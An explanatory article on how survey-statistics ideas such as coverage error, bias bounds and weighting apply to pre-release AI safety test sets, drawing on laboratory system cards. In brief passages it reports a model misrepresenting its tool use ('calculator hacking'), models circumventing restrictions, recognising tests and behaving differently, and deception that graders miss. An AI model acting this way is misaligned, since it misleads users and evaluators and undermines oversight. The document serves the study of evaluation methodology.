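# Coverage error in AI safety evaluation sets drawn from internal testers

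## Where safety test prompts come from and what they are meant to measure

AI laboratories test a language model before release by giving it a collection of prompts. A person or another model grades the responses for failures, and the laboratory publishes the results in a system card, the report on testing and safety that accompanies the model. Many of the prompts are written by internal testers, who are the laboratory's employees and contractors, and others come from records of employees' own work with the model. People who use the model after release ask for different things, in other languages, at other lengths and for other reasons. This mismatch can cause what survey researchers call coverage error, which occurs when the source of a sample omits part of the population, or includes it in the wrong proportion, and that part differs from the rest in what the survey measures. Safety tests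 are meant to measure the failure rate, the share of a released model's responses in which a fixed grading rule finds a given unwanted behaviour. Some studies count failing conversations or affected users instead, so a reported rate needs to include its unit.

Safety test conversations can differ greatly from ordinary use. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it tested how the model handles influence operations, which are covert campaigns that present one actor's message as the opinion of many. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that policy experts on the staff write a specification of an imaginary user, with a persona, objectives and tactics, and another Claude model then plays that user, revealing its deceptive intent gradually. Sixteen scenarios, run ten times each, gave 160 conversations. On an ordinary day, by contrast, some ChatGPT users want help with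 school assignments or are informally trying out what the model can do, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports. Very few have an influence operation in mind. If the model fails Anthropic's test, Anthropic learns that a patient propagandist can get help from it, but not how many people in a day of ordinary use will get a bad answer, or about what.

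### The sources of test cases

When staff write the prompts, the laboratory controls their subject and wording. Anthropic's single harmful requests for Fable 5.1 cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, so the company's rules, rather than user demand, set the list of topics. Some other sets draw on what users ask. For Claude Opus 5, whose system card dates from July 2026, Anthropic used 300 election prompts that break its usage policy and 300 harmless ones, all "grounded in patterns observed in real usage". The laboratory still chose the even split between harmful and harmless prompts.

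Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail, with the tester adapting to the model's responses along the way. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, on tasks that each required a working attack on a publicly documented software flaw. Anthropic also engages crowd workers through outside platforms for adversarial testing. OpenAI reuses multi-turn attack strategies from internal red-teaming in the jailbreak test in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety guardrails. OpenAI reports the model's success in the worst case rather than on average.

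Employees often use a model before its public release, and their logs include cases that nobody wrote as a test. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic and found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That traffic mixes employees' real work with transcripts of evaluations, so the percentage is not a failure rate among employees, let alone among customers. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) from employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. They used these to estimate how the next model would behave in the same setting, so employees were the right people to sample.

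Production traffic, meaning users' conversations with a released model, can yield two very different test sets. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real user prompts that the company chose because earlier models had failed on them. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI uses a related set of conversations that users flagged as containing errors. Both sets contain users' real wording, but they are heavily selected.

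The alternative is to sample production traffic at random. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take a uniform sample of user turns from past ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each sampled turn, and have the new model write the next response. Of these sources, only this one takes its mix of requests from what the public actually sends.

### Stress tests and prevalence estimates

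Safety tests can measure whether anyone can get the model to fail (a stress test) or how often users will see it fail after deployment (a prevalence estimate). Laboratories have generally used the same prompts for both, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges, although the two goals require opposite kinds of sample.

Stress tests use strange and hostile prompts because they are meant to show whether a model can be made to fail. One working attack is enough to show that it can, even if finding the attack took a patient specialist 74 hours. Random samples are poorly suited to finding rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, and some failures would be serious enough to matter at far lower rates.

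A stress set alone is not enough to estimate the prevalence of failures, because it does not measure how often users send harmful requests. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of Anthropic's single harmful requests and failed on the other 5.33% when the company sent them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). If such requests made up one in a hundred of all user messages, they would produce about 53 failures per 100,000 responses. If they made up one in ten thousand, the figure would be about 0.5. The test result would be the same in both cases, because Anthropic decided how many harmful requests the set would hold. Both estimates also assume that users' harmful requests are about as hard to handle as Anthropic's, which the set cannot establish.

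GPT-5.5 Instant broke OpenAI's policy on about 30% of the Challenging Prompts in the gore category, but OpenAI warns in the system card that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI built the set around past failures because its older tests had become too easy to show progress. A high error rate is useful for that purpose because it leaves room to measure improvement.

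One test in the same card does try to convert a stress score into an everyday rate. It checks the model's responses to more than 600 prompts for gender stereotypes. OpenAI chose the prompts to be an order of magnitude more difficult than standard traffic, so it divides the resulting score by ten. This gives the right rate only if the model produces biased responses ten times as often on these prompts as on ordinary ones. That ratio may not hold for a newer model, because the prompts are ones on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses. The newer model may have improved on those prompts and on little else, in which case dividing by ten makes the everyday rate look too low.

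### What survey researchers call these things

The vocabulary for such problems long predates language models, and the usual example is a poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*. In 1936 the magazine mailed straw ballots to about 10 million people and got nearly 2.4 million back. It forecast that the Republican Alf Landon would take 54% of the vote and President Franklin Roosevelt 41%, but Roosevelt won 61%. Most textbooks blame the mailing list, which came mainly from telephone directories and car registers and so over-represented the well-off during the Depression. *3.3.1 Representation*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, adds a second fault, that Landon's supporters were more likely to reply.

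The second fault may have been the larger one. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, used a May 1937 Gallup survey that asked people whether they had received a ballot, whether they had returned it and how they had voted. Owners of telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt, and so had the overwhelming majority of people who received a ballot but didn't return it. Respondents were recalling events from half a year earlier, so the exact shares may be off, but the survey suggests that the magazine could have predicted the right winner from its existing list if everyone had replied.

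The main terms carry over to safety tests as follows.

| Term | *Literary Digest*, 1936 | Test of a model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Target population: all the cases that the claim is about | Voters in the presidential election | Usually the model's future production traffic |
| Sampling frame: the list or source that supplies the cases | About 10 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registers | The ideas of the staff who write prompts, the logs of staff use, or stored user conversations |
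| Coverage: how well the frame matches the target population | Poorer voters were scarce on the list | Some languages, products and purposes are scarce or missing |
| Inclusion probability: the chance that a given case enters the sample | The magazine wrote to everyone on the list and to nobody else | Equal for all eligible user turns in a uniform sample, unknown for hand-written prompts |

The target population needs to be defined more carefully in AI testing than in an election, because it includes the product as well as the people. When Anthropic ran its harmful requests through its own consumer site, claude.ai, with the system prompt in place, the share of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, which cut the failure rate to less than a tenth of what it had been. A claim about "the model" that doesn't specify the product could refer to either figure. The population also consists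 of future conversations, so even a random sample of production traffic uses last month's users as stand-ins for next month's. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, world events and the seasons can change what people ask, and that a more capable model may attract uses that don't appear in the old logs.

Inclusion probability also depends on the sampling unit. In a uniform sample of user turns, a conversation with forty turns is about forty times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. This weighting is correct for estimating a failure rate per response, but it gives far too much weight to long conversations if the result is read as a rate per conversation.

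For hand-written sets, the probability that a given kind of interaction is included is unknown, and for some kinds it is zero. Anthropic's set covers seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), so a harmful request in Spanish had no chance of entering it. Challenging Prompts have a different defect, because a prompt's chance of inclusion depends on whether an earlier model failed on it, which is almost the same as what a prevalence estimate is supposed to measure.

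### Four kinds of error

Coverage error arises only when the frame omits or misweights part of the target population and that part has a different failure rate. If Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests in Spanish exactly as well as those in the seven tested languages, leaving out Spanish does not change the overall failure rate. (Salganik calls the mismatch between frame and population coverage error, and the resulting distortion coverage bias.) The size of the error depends on how strongly inclusion in the frame is correlated with failure, and it can be large even in an enormous sample.

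The most troublesome gaps in a test set are the failures nobody knows about. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a behavior the company calls calculator hacking, in which it used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This failure appears on harmless requests, and policy staff writing harmful ones have little reason to include an arithmetic question.

Sampling error arises because chance determines which cases enter the sample. It shrinks as the sample grows, and it is typically the only error that a published margin describes. Anthropic reports a margin of 0.73 percentage points either way for its 94.67% figure. That margin cannot account for kinds of requests that are missing from the set. *Bit by Bit* points out that the *Literary Digest* had no sampling error, because it wrote to everyone on its list.

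Nonresponse occurs when people whom the frame covers do not take part. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent is a user's refusal to let the laboratory use their conversations. OpenAI's simulation leaves out users who refuse, along with Temporary Chats, a mode that people choose for conversations they do not want in their history. It also leaves out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software, Codex sessions, employees, and any conversation with an attached file, but OpenAI chose these exclusions, so they fall under coverage. The distinction matters because OpenAI can extend its pipeline to handle attachments but cannot use engineering to obtain conversations that people refused to share.

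People who opt out may well differ from the rest. They could have more private matters to discuss, and advice on illness, debt or a failing marriage may go wrong at different rates than help with homework. The published results don't show whether this is the case. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against production traffic after release, but that traffic had passed through the same filters, so a forecast could match it closely and still be wrong about the people the filters removed.

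Measurement error arises after the sample is complete, when graders score the responses. Graders for deception often rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intent, so they will undercount deception if the reasoning omits that intent. Graders can also overcount failures. Anthropic deliberately graded responses to harmful requests conservatively, and its count of failures for Fable 5.1 includes many responses that actively discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail.

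The model can also cause measurement error if it recognises a test and behaves better, or just differently, than it would with a real user. Hand-written tests are especially prone to this; a detector built on GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of the traditional tests that OpenAI gave it. OpenAI notes that prompts from production traffic, including those selected for difficulty, mostly avoid the problem. But even if a model treats a Challenging Prompt as an ordinary user message, the failure rate over the whole set is still many times higher than the rate users would experience.

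## How large coverage error can be

Coverage error has a simple formula when a sampling frame includes some of the traffic and leaves out the rest entirely. Let *u* be the share of responses that the frame leaves out, *c* the failure rate among covered responses and *m* the failure rate among missing ones. The true failure rate is the average of the two weighted by size, (1 − *u*)*c* + *um*. A test that samples evenly from the covered traffic estimates *c*, and subtracting the true rate from *c* leaves the bias:

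bias = *u* × (*c* − *m*)

A large gap in coverage causes no error if the rate being measured is the same among those covered and those missed. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990), the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, missed an estimated 23% of Hispanic males aged 14 and over. If the share out of work were ten percentage points higher among those it missed than among those it reached, a figure based only on those it reached would be 2.3 points too low.

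Suppose a laboratory's test set covers 80% of a model's future traffic, and the model fails there 10 times per 100,000 responses. It fails 100 times per 100,000 in the other 20%, which is perhaps in languages that nobody on the staff speaks. The true rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 28 per 100,000. The test set would give an estimate of about 10, and the formula gives the shortfall as 0.2 × (10 − 100) = −18.

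Adding prompts from the same sources makes this result more precise but no closer to the true rate of 28 per 100,000. With 10,000 prompts, the laboratory would expect one failure, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 56 per 100,000. That interval includes the true rate. With 10 million prompts, it would expect 1,000 failures, and the interval would narrow to about 9.4 to 10.6 per 100,000, which no longer includes the true rate.

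When failures are rare, a test can also understate the failure rate by far more than it can overstate it. If the model never failed in the missing 20%, the true rate would be 8 per 100,000, and the test would overstate it by 2 per 100,000. If the model always failed there, the test would understate the rate by almost 20,000 per 100,000.

### Selection that depends on failure

Eckman and Kreuter's *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* defines full coverage as requiring every member of the population to have a known and positive chance of selection. A test set can fall short of this without excluding any part of the traffic if it is much more likely to include some kinds of message than others. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are an extreme case because they all come from past failures.

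Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that holds for any pattern of selection. Give every response in the population two marks. The first is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if the response is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. Then

sample rate − true rate = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two marks across the whole population, *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the failure mark, which equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when the true failure rate is *p*. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity holds without statistical assumptions because the gap between a sample average and a population average equals the covariance of the two marks divided by *f*. Writing that covariance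 as a correlation times two standard deviations gives the three factors.

Random sampling works because it keeps *ρ* extremely small, typically around 1/√*N* in a population of *N*. This offsets the second factor, which is very large when the sample is a tiny part of the population. Without random selection, *ρ* may not be small enough to offset it.

Suppose a model will produce a billion responses, and 0.01% of them, or 100,000, will be failures. A test set of 10,000 responses makes *f* 0.00001. The second factor is then about 316 and *σ* is about 0.01, so their product is about 3.16. A correlation of 0.016 therefore adds about 5 percentage points to the measured failure rate, making it about 5% when the true rate is 0.01%. This error is about 500 times as large as the error from guessing zero without running the test.

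A correlation of 0.016 reflects very strong selection here, though in most research it would count as negligible. The test set contains about 500 of the population's 100,000 failures, so each failure had a 1 in 200 chance of entering it, compared with about 1 in 105,000 for each harmless response. Selection this strong is quite plausible in a set like Challenging Prompts, as the 30% error rate in its gore category suggests.

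The correlation can be only slightly negative. Its lower limit is about −0.00003, reached when the sample contains no failures and the measured rate is therefore 0.01 percentage points below the true one. Its upper limit is about +0.32, reached when every response in the sample is a failure. Meng gives the general form of these limits for yes-or-no outcomes.

Coverage error can still be serious at the correlation's small lower limit of −0.00003, where the laboratory finds no failures and reports a rate of zero for a model that will fail 100,000 times. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about this size in a population of a billion. A random sample of 10,000 responses would contain one failure on average, and 37% of the time it would contain none. A laboratory that finds no failures in 10,000 responses therefore cannot tell whether the model never fails, the set avoids its failures,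 or the sample missed them by chance.

Meng's identity treats the sample as part of the population. Hand-written prompts don't come from real conversations, so the identity applies to an AI test only if each prompt stands in for a similar user message. It also requires graders that record outcomes accurately. Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the test alone, because every case in the test is marked as included. That requires an outside benchmark, such as the failure rate in production traffic after release.

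Opinion polls can be checked against election results. Using a large online survey from 2016, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. He then imagined pooled polls covering 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. In a tied race, that correlation would mean that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. An estimate from those 2.3 million answers would be only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of about 400 people (the effective sample size).

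### A survey of 250,000 people with an effective sample size below ten

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted vaccinations, which gave researchers an unusually good benchmark. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with that count.

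| Survey | Typical number of answers | Sampling frame | Overestimate of first-dose vaccination, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Households with a known phone number or email address, about 81% of the Census Bureau's address file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | A panel that Ipsos recruited by post from a national address list | 4.2 points |

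In April 2021 the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. Its confidence intervals were too narrow to see when plotted, and they were far from the CDC's official figure. The Axios–Ipsos survey's much wider intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error was still between 14 and 20 points.

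Some of the error came from who was in the frame. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither, and when Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 such people from one round in March, the estimated vaccination rate rose by half a percentage point. The Facebook survey had far too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. Household Pulse used weights to match the population's education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high, so matching known proportions isn't always enough to remove the error.

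Similar errors appeared in other countries. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with about 25,000 respondents, compared with 14% in one with about 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of adults under 60 and found that 29 differed significantly from the benchmark, with a median error of 9.8 points. But a small sample does not by itself prevent such errors. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys in the US, and two of them also missed the official figure.

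The Facebook survey's operators disputed what the comparison showed in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a response to an early draft that put the effective sample size at 20. They had designed the survey to follow trends and compare places, and a roughly constant bias does little harm to either use. A random sample of 20 people could not include someone from every state, and in their simulations it would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March 2021.

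Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected to treating *ρ* as a measure of a survey's quality. The correlation depends on how common the outcome is, so it can rise as more people get vaccinated even if each person's chance of answering never changes. And when answers are wrong, the calculation counts the resulting error as selection error. They imagine a perfect random sample visited by an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated *ρ* would be large although the sample had no defect. Some respondents in the real surveys may also have falsely claimed to be vaccinated, so the 17 points are an upper estimate of the error from respondent selection only if other errors did not offset it.

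Their argument that comparisons remain valid is weaker than it looks, because both large surveys also exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising. It still partly applies to AI testing. If the omitted traffic would rank two models in the same order as the test set does, an unrepresentative set can show which model fails less often, though not how often either will fail.

### When a test finds no failures

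Safety tests often find no instances of the worst behaviours. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent random trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Higher rates would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03%, or 30 failures per 100,000 responses.

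The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, and suggested using it when there are more than 30 patients. Drug regulators use it for side effects that did not appear in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule also works for subgroups, which makes it a useful check on a large test set. If only 200 of the 10,000 prompts are in Hindi, the bound for responses in Hindi is 3/200, or 1.5%, fifty times the bound for the whole set.

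Laboratories often run the same prompt several times, which can make the rule misleading. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 1,000 prompts with ten runs each, and that the model either always fails on a given prompt or never does. The nine extra runs then add no information, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.03%. In practice the runs will vary somewhat, so the right figure lies between the two. (Going below the bound to estimate failures that no test has produced takes further assumptions about how rare failures relate to common ones.)

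Even if the trials are fully independent, the bound applies only to the traffic the laboratory sampled from at random, so 10,000 clean results provide no upper bound for the traffic it left out.

### Bounds that include the untested traffic

*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) sets out a method for determining what data show about a whole population when part of it is unobserved. As in the bias formula, the overall failure rate is the covered share times the covered rate, plus the uncovered share times the uncovered rate. The test estimates the covered rate. If the laboratory knows the two shares, the only unknown is the uncovered rate, which must be between 0 and 100%. Setting it to 0 and then to 100% gives the lowest and highest overall rates that fit the evidence.

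Suppose the 10,000 clean trials came from 95% of traffic and nobody tested the other 5%. The upper bound on the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.03%. Almost all of it comes from the untested traffic. A million clean trials from the same 95% would lower the bound only to 5.0003%. Drawing the original 10,000 from 99% of traffic would lower it to 1.03%.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied the method to nonresponse in election polls and noted that it extends to coverage error. One of their examples is a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which had a published margin of error of 2.8 points. Interviewers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Trump.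 Without assumptions about the voters who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

The usual complaint about an interval this wide is that its extremes are implausible. Nobody thinks that almost every voter who ignored the call supported the same candidate. It is equally hard to believe that a model which never failed in 10,000 trials would fail on every message in the remaining 5%, because users would notice. Real errors also tend to be much smaller than the worst case. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) cites research by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, who found that election polls missed by about twice what the usual formula implies.

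A worst-case bound can also lead to poor decisions. If one model's failure rate on covered traffic is at most 0.03% and another's is at most 0.3%, their overall bounds are 5.03% and 5.29%, which are nearly the same even though the test results differ tenfold. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that, for events that have not yet occurred, deliberately cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" by using whatever relevant information exists.

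These are good reasons not to treat 5.03% as a forecast, but they don't justify reporting 0.03% for all traffic. The record of election polls is also of limited help. Pollsters can check their methods against results every few years, and they mostly measure shares close to one half, where an error of a few points cannot change the order of magnitude. If a laboratory reports a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 28, the error is only 0.018 percentage points, but there are nearly three times as many failures as reported.

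The choice is therefore about which assumption to make. Without one, as Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed for survey nonresponse, the data generally support only bounds. Manski describes a trade-off in which stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them less credible, with a wide middle ground between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number. For the example of 10,000 clean trials on 95% of traffic, that middle ground looks like this:

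| Assumption about the untested 5% | Upper bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is no higher than the bound for tested traffic | 0.03% |
| It is at most 10 times that bound | 0.04% |
| It is at most 1% | 0.08% |
| It is at most 100 times that bound | 0.18% |
| None | 5.03% |

Even a generous limit on the failure rate in untested traffic narrows the bound greatly, but such a limit is hard to support because the clean trials provide no evidence about traffic they didn't cover. Allowing for a tenfold difference between the failure rates in tested and untested traffic may be too little, since adding claude.ai's system prompt changed Fable 5.1's failure rate on the same harmful requests by more than a factor of ten.

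The best way to get a bound is to test a small random sample of the missing traffic. By the rule of three, 300 trials there without a failure would support the 1% ceiling in the table and lower the overall bound from 5.03% to about 0.08%. Because this combines two 95% bounds, it holds with at least 90% confidence. Another million trials on the covered traffic would barely change the 5.03%. If the missing 5% consists of requests in Spanish, a laboratory with permission to use such conversations can easily collect 300 of them. But if it consists of conversations that users have refused to share, any bound has to rest on an assumption about how those users differ from everyone else.

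## When weighting can correct an unrepresentative set

A test set that contains every kind of user conversation, but in the wrong proportions, can still give the right failure rate if the laboratory counts some cases more than others. Survey researchers call this weighting. Their methods differ mainly in what the researcher has to know about the population.

In a hypothetical example, employees use a new model for a month before release, and graders check 2,000 of their conversations. The laboratory also knows the mix of topics in its production traffic.

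| Topic | Staff conversations | Failures | Failure rate | Share of staff set | Share of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,600 | 2 | 0.125% | 80% | 30% |
| Office work | 300 | 1 | 0.33% | 15% | 40% |
| Personal advice | 100 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 30% |

Four failures in 2,000 conversations is a raw failure rate of 0.20%. This underestimates the rate for users because the staff set is mostly coding, where the model fails least.

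### Weighting by the chance of selection

Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952 that each sampled case be weighted by one divided by its inclusion probability. A conversation with a 1 in 3,000 chance of entering the test set would stand for 3,000 conversations. The estimated number of failures is right on average because a failure with inclusion probability *π* adds 1/*π* to the estimate with probability *π* and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is exactly one.

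In a month with a million user conversations, 300,000 are about personal advice, so each of the 100 staff conversations on that topic represents 3,000 user conversations. Each office conversation represents about 1,333, and each coding conversation 187.5. With two coding failures, one office failure and one personal advice failure, the estimated total is 2 × 187.5 + 1,333 + 3,000, or about 4,708 failures in a million conversations. This weighted rate of 0.47% is more than double the raw one. The estimate treats the staff conversations on each topic as a random sample of users' conversations on that topic, although they were not sampled that way.

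The weighted rate is also less precise than a sample of 2,000 suggests. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size after weighting:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Dividing each topic's share of production traffic by its share of the staff set gives weights of 0.375 for coding, 2.67 for office work and 6 for personal advice. Over all the conversations, the weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to about 5,958, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 671. This is too high because the formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every group, and here the largest weight falls on the topic with the most variable outcomes. Calculating the variance directly gives an effective sample size of about 436.

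One failed conversation about personal advice accounts for 0.30 percentage points of the 0.47% weighted failure rate. Without it, the rate would be 0.17%, and a second such failure would raise the rate to 0.77%. Checking another 1,000 coding conversations would raise Kish's effective sample size only from 671 to 681, while checking another 1,000 about personal advice would raise it to about 1,489.

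Weighting also magnifies graders' mistakes. A false alarm in personal advice counts sixteen times as much as one in coding. Survey statisticians face the same problem, and *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that corrections for selection bias are reliable only if the recorded answers are accurate.

### Weighting by the make-up of the population

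Post-stratification gives the same 0.47% without inclusion probabilities. The researcher divides the population into groups, called cells, estimates each cell's failure rate from the sample, and averages the rates, weighted by each cell's share of the population. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.125% + 0.4 × 0.33% + 0.3 × 1%.

Post-stratification also helps compare tests over time. If next month's staff set had 1,000 coding conversations, 500 about office work and 500 about personal advice, the raw rate would rise from 0.20% to about 0.40% with no change in the model, but the post-stratified rate would stay the same. Similar changes in who responds have misled people about election polls. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that during the 2012 US presidential campaign, the mix of people who answered polls varied more in response to events than voting intentions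 did.

Topic alone is rarely enough to define the cells. A laboratory may also want to adjust for language, length and product, but it may know what share of its traffic is in Hindi and what share is about personal advice without knowing what share is both. Raking needs only the separate shares. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes the procedure. The researcher adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on the first variable, then does the same for the second. This may disturb the first match, so the researcher goes through the variables repeatedly until all of them match.

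Raking assumes that each variable affects the outcome separately (Elliott and Valliant, 2017, *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*), so it can miss failures concentrated in one combination of groups. For example, Hindi conversations might make up half of both the test set and the traffic, and conversations about personal advice might also make up half of both. The separate shares already match, so raking changes nothing. But Hindi conversations about personal advice could still make up 40% of the traffic and only 10% of the test set. If the model fails in 1% of those conversations and never elsewhere, the true failure rate is 0.4% and the raked estimate is 0.1%.

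Post-stratifying on every combination would solve this, but many cells would then hold few conversations or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is a compromise. The researcher fits a model that predicts the outcome from the characteristics that define the cells. Where data are scarce, the model pulls its estimates towards the average. The researcher then uses the model to predict a rate for every cell and averages these rates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

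Elliott and Valliant give a simple version, in which the estimate for a group is

*λ* × (the group's own rate) + (1 − *λ*) × (the rate in the whole sample), with *λ* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

*n* is the number of cases in the group, *σ*² is the variance of outcomes within groups, and *τ*² is the variance of the true rates between groups. The more cases a group has, the more weight its own rate gets.

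In the staff example, the result depends heavily on *τ*. If *τ* is half a percentage point, the estimate for personal advice falls from 1% to 0.64%, and the overall rate falls from 0.47% to 0.35%. If *τ* is a tenth of a point, the overall rate falls to 0.21%, which removes nearly all of the correction. Four failures are too few to show which value is right. Elliott and Valliant report that simple models of this kind were somewhat fragile in simulations and could shrink the differences between groups too much.

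### Estimating the weights from a reference sample

A laboratory can also estimate weights by comparing its staff conversations with a random sample of production traffic. The calculation relies on the importance-weighting identity:

production failure rate = average over staff conversations of [failure mark × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The failure mark is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the share of production traffic made up of conversations of type *x*, and *q*(*x*) is that type's share of staff conversations. Type *x* contributes its staff share, times the ratio, times its failure rate. The staff share cancels, which leaves the production share times the failure rate. The identity holds if each type fails equally often in both sources and the staff share is above zero for every type that users send. (The same identity has a separate use in estimating how often a model produces very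 rare outputs.)

To estimate the ratio, the laboratory can pool equal numbers of staff and production conversations and train a classifier to tell them apart. With 2,000 conversations from each source, the pool would contain about 600 production conversations about personal advice and 100 from staff. The odds that one of these conversations came from production are 6 to 1, which matches the weight of 6 in the example. The classifier can also use language, length and other features without dividing the data into cells. Elliott and Valliant derive "pseudo-weights" for volunteer surveys in this way, with an adjustment for a reference sample in which people had unequal chances of selection.

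These weights are only as good as the model behind them, and a second model can provide some insurance. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, combine the two as follows:

1. Use the volunteer sample to fit a model that predicts the outcome from known characteristics.
2. Apply that model to a random reference sample, for which the outcome is unknown, and average the predictions.
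3. Return to the volunteer sample, subtract each prediction from the actual outcome, and take the weighted average of these differences.
4. Add the two averages.

The result approaches the right answer as the samples grow if either the weights or the predictions are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. In the staff example, suppose the weights are correct but the outcome model wrongly predicts a failure rate of 0.20% for every topic. The weighted average difference between actual and predicted failure rates is then 0.27 points, and adding it to the average prediction of 0.20% gives 0.47%. If instead the predictions are right for each topic but the weights are wrongly equal, the average prediction is 0.47% and the differences average to zero, so the total is still 0.47%.

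Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations of 20,000, leaving one of four relevant variables out of either the weighting model or the outcome model. Weighting alone gave invalid results when the variable was missing from the first, and prediction alone failed when it was missing from the second. The doubly robust estimate performed well in both cases. Chen and colleagues did not simulate leaving the variable out of both models. That mistake is more likely in safety testing, because a laboratory that never recorded a user's age cannot include it in either model.

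### The three conditions

Each of these methods can remove selection bias only under certain conditions. Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues (2017), in *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys*, took theirs from research on cause and effect, where researchers often have to learn from data without random assignment. In slides from the same year, *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017), the lead author names and defines the three conditions:

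- Exchangeability: the researcher has measured every variable that is related to both inclusion in the sample and the outcome. Within groups that share the same values of those variables, sampled and unsampled cases then have the same failure rate.
- Positivity: no kind of case with distinctive outcomes is systematically missing from the sample.
- Composition: the sample has the same mix of relevant characteristics as the population. If it doesn't, the researcher needs to know the population's mix in order to adjust the sample.

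Positivity fails in the staff example as soon as some users belong to a group with no testers. Suppose schoolchildren account for 10% of production traffic, and the original three groups shrink to 27%, 36% and 27%. The weight for schoolchildren would be 10% divided by 0%, which is undefined. Rescaling the other weights gives an estimate of 0.47% again, no matter how often the model fails with schoolchildren. If it fails in 5% of their conversations, the true rate is 0.92%.

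Some methods produce an estimate even when a group is missing from the set. MRP can fill the empty cell for children with a prediction from adults' conversations, but the set has no children's conversations to test the assumption behind that prediction. Chen and colleagues assume there are no such gaps, calling them "a rather complicated issue" that they do not pursue.

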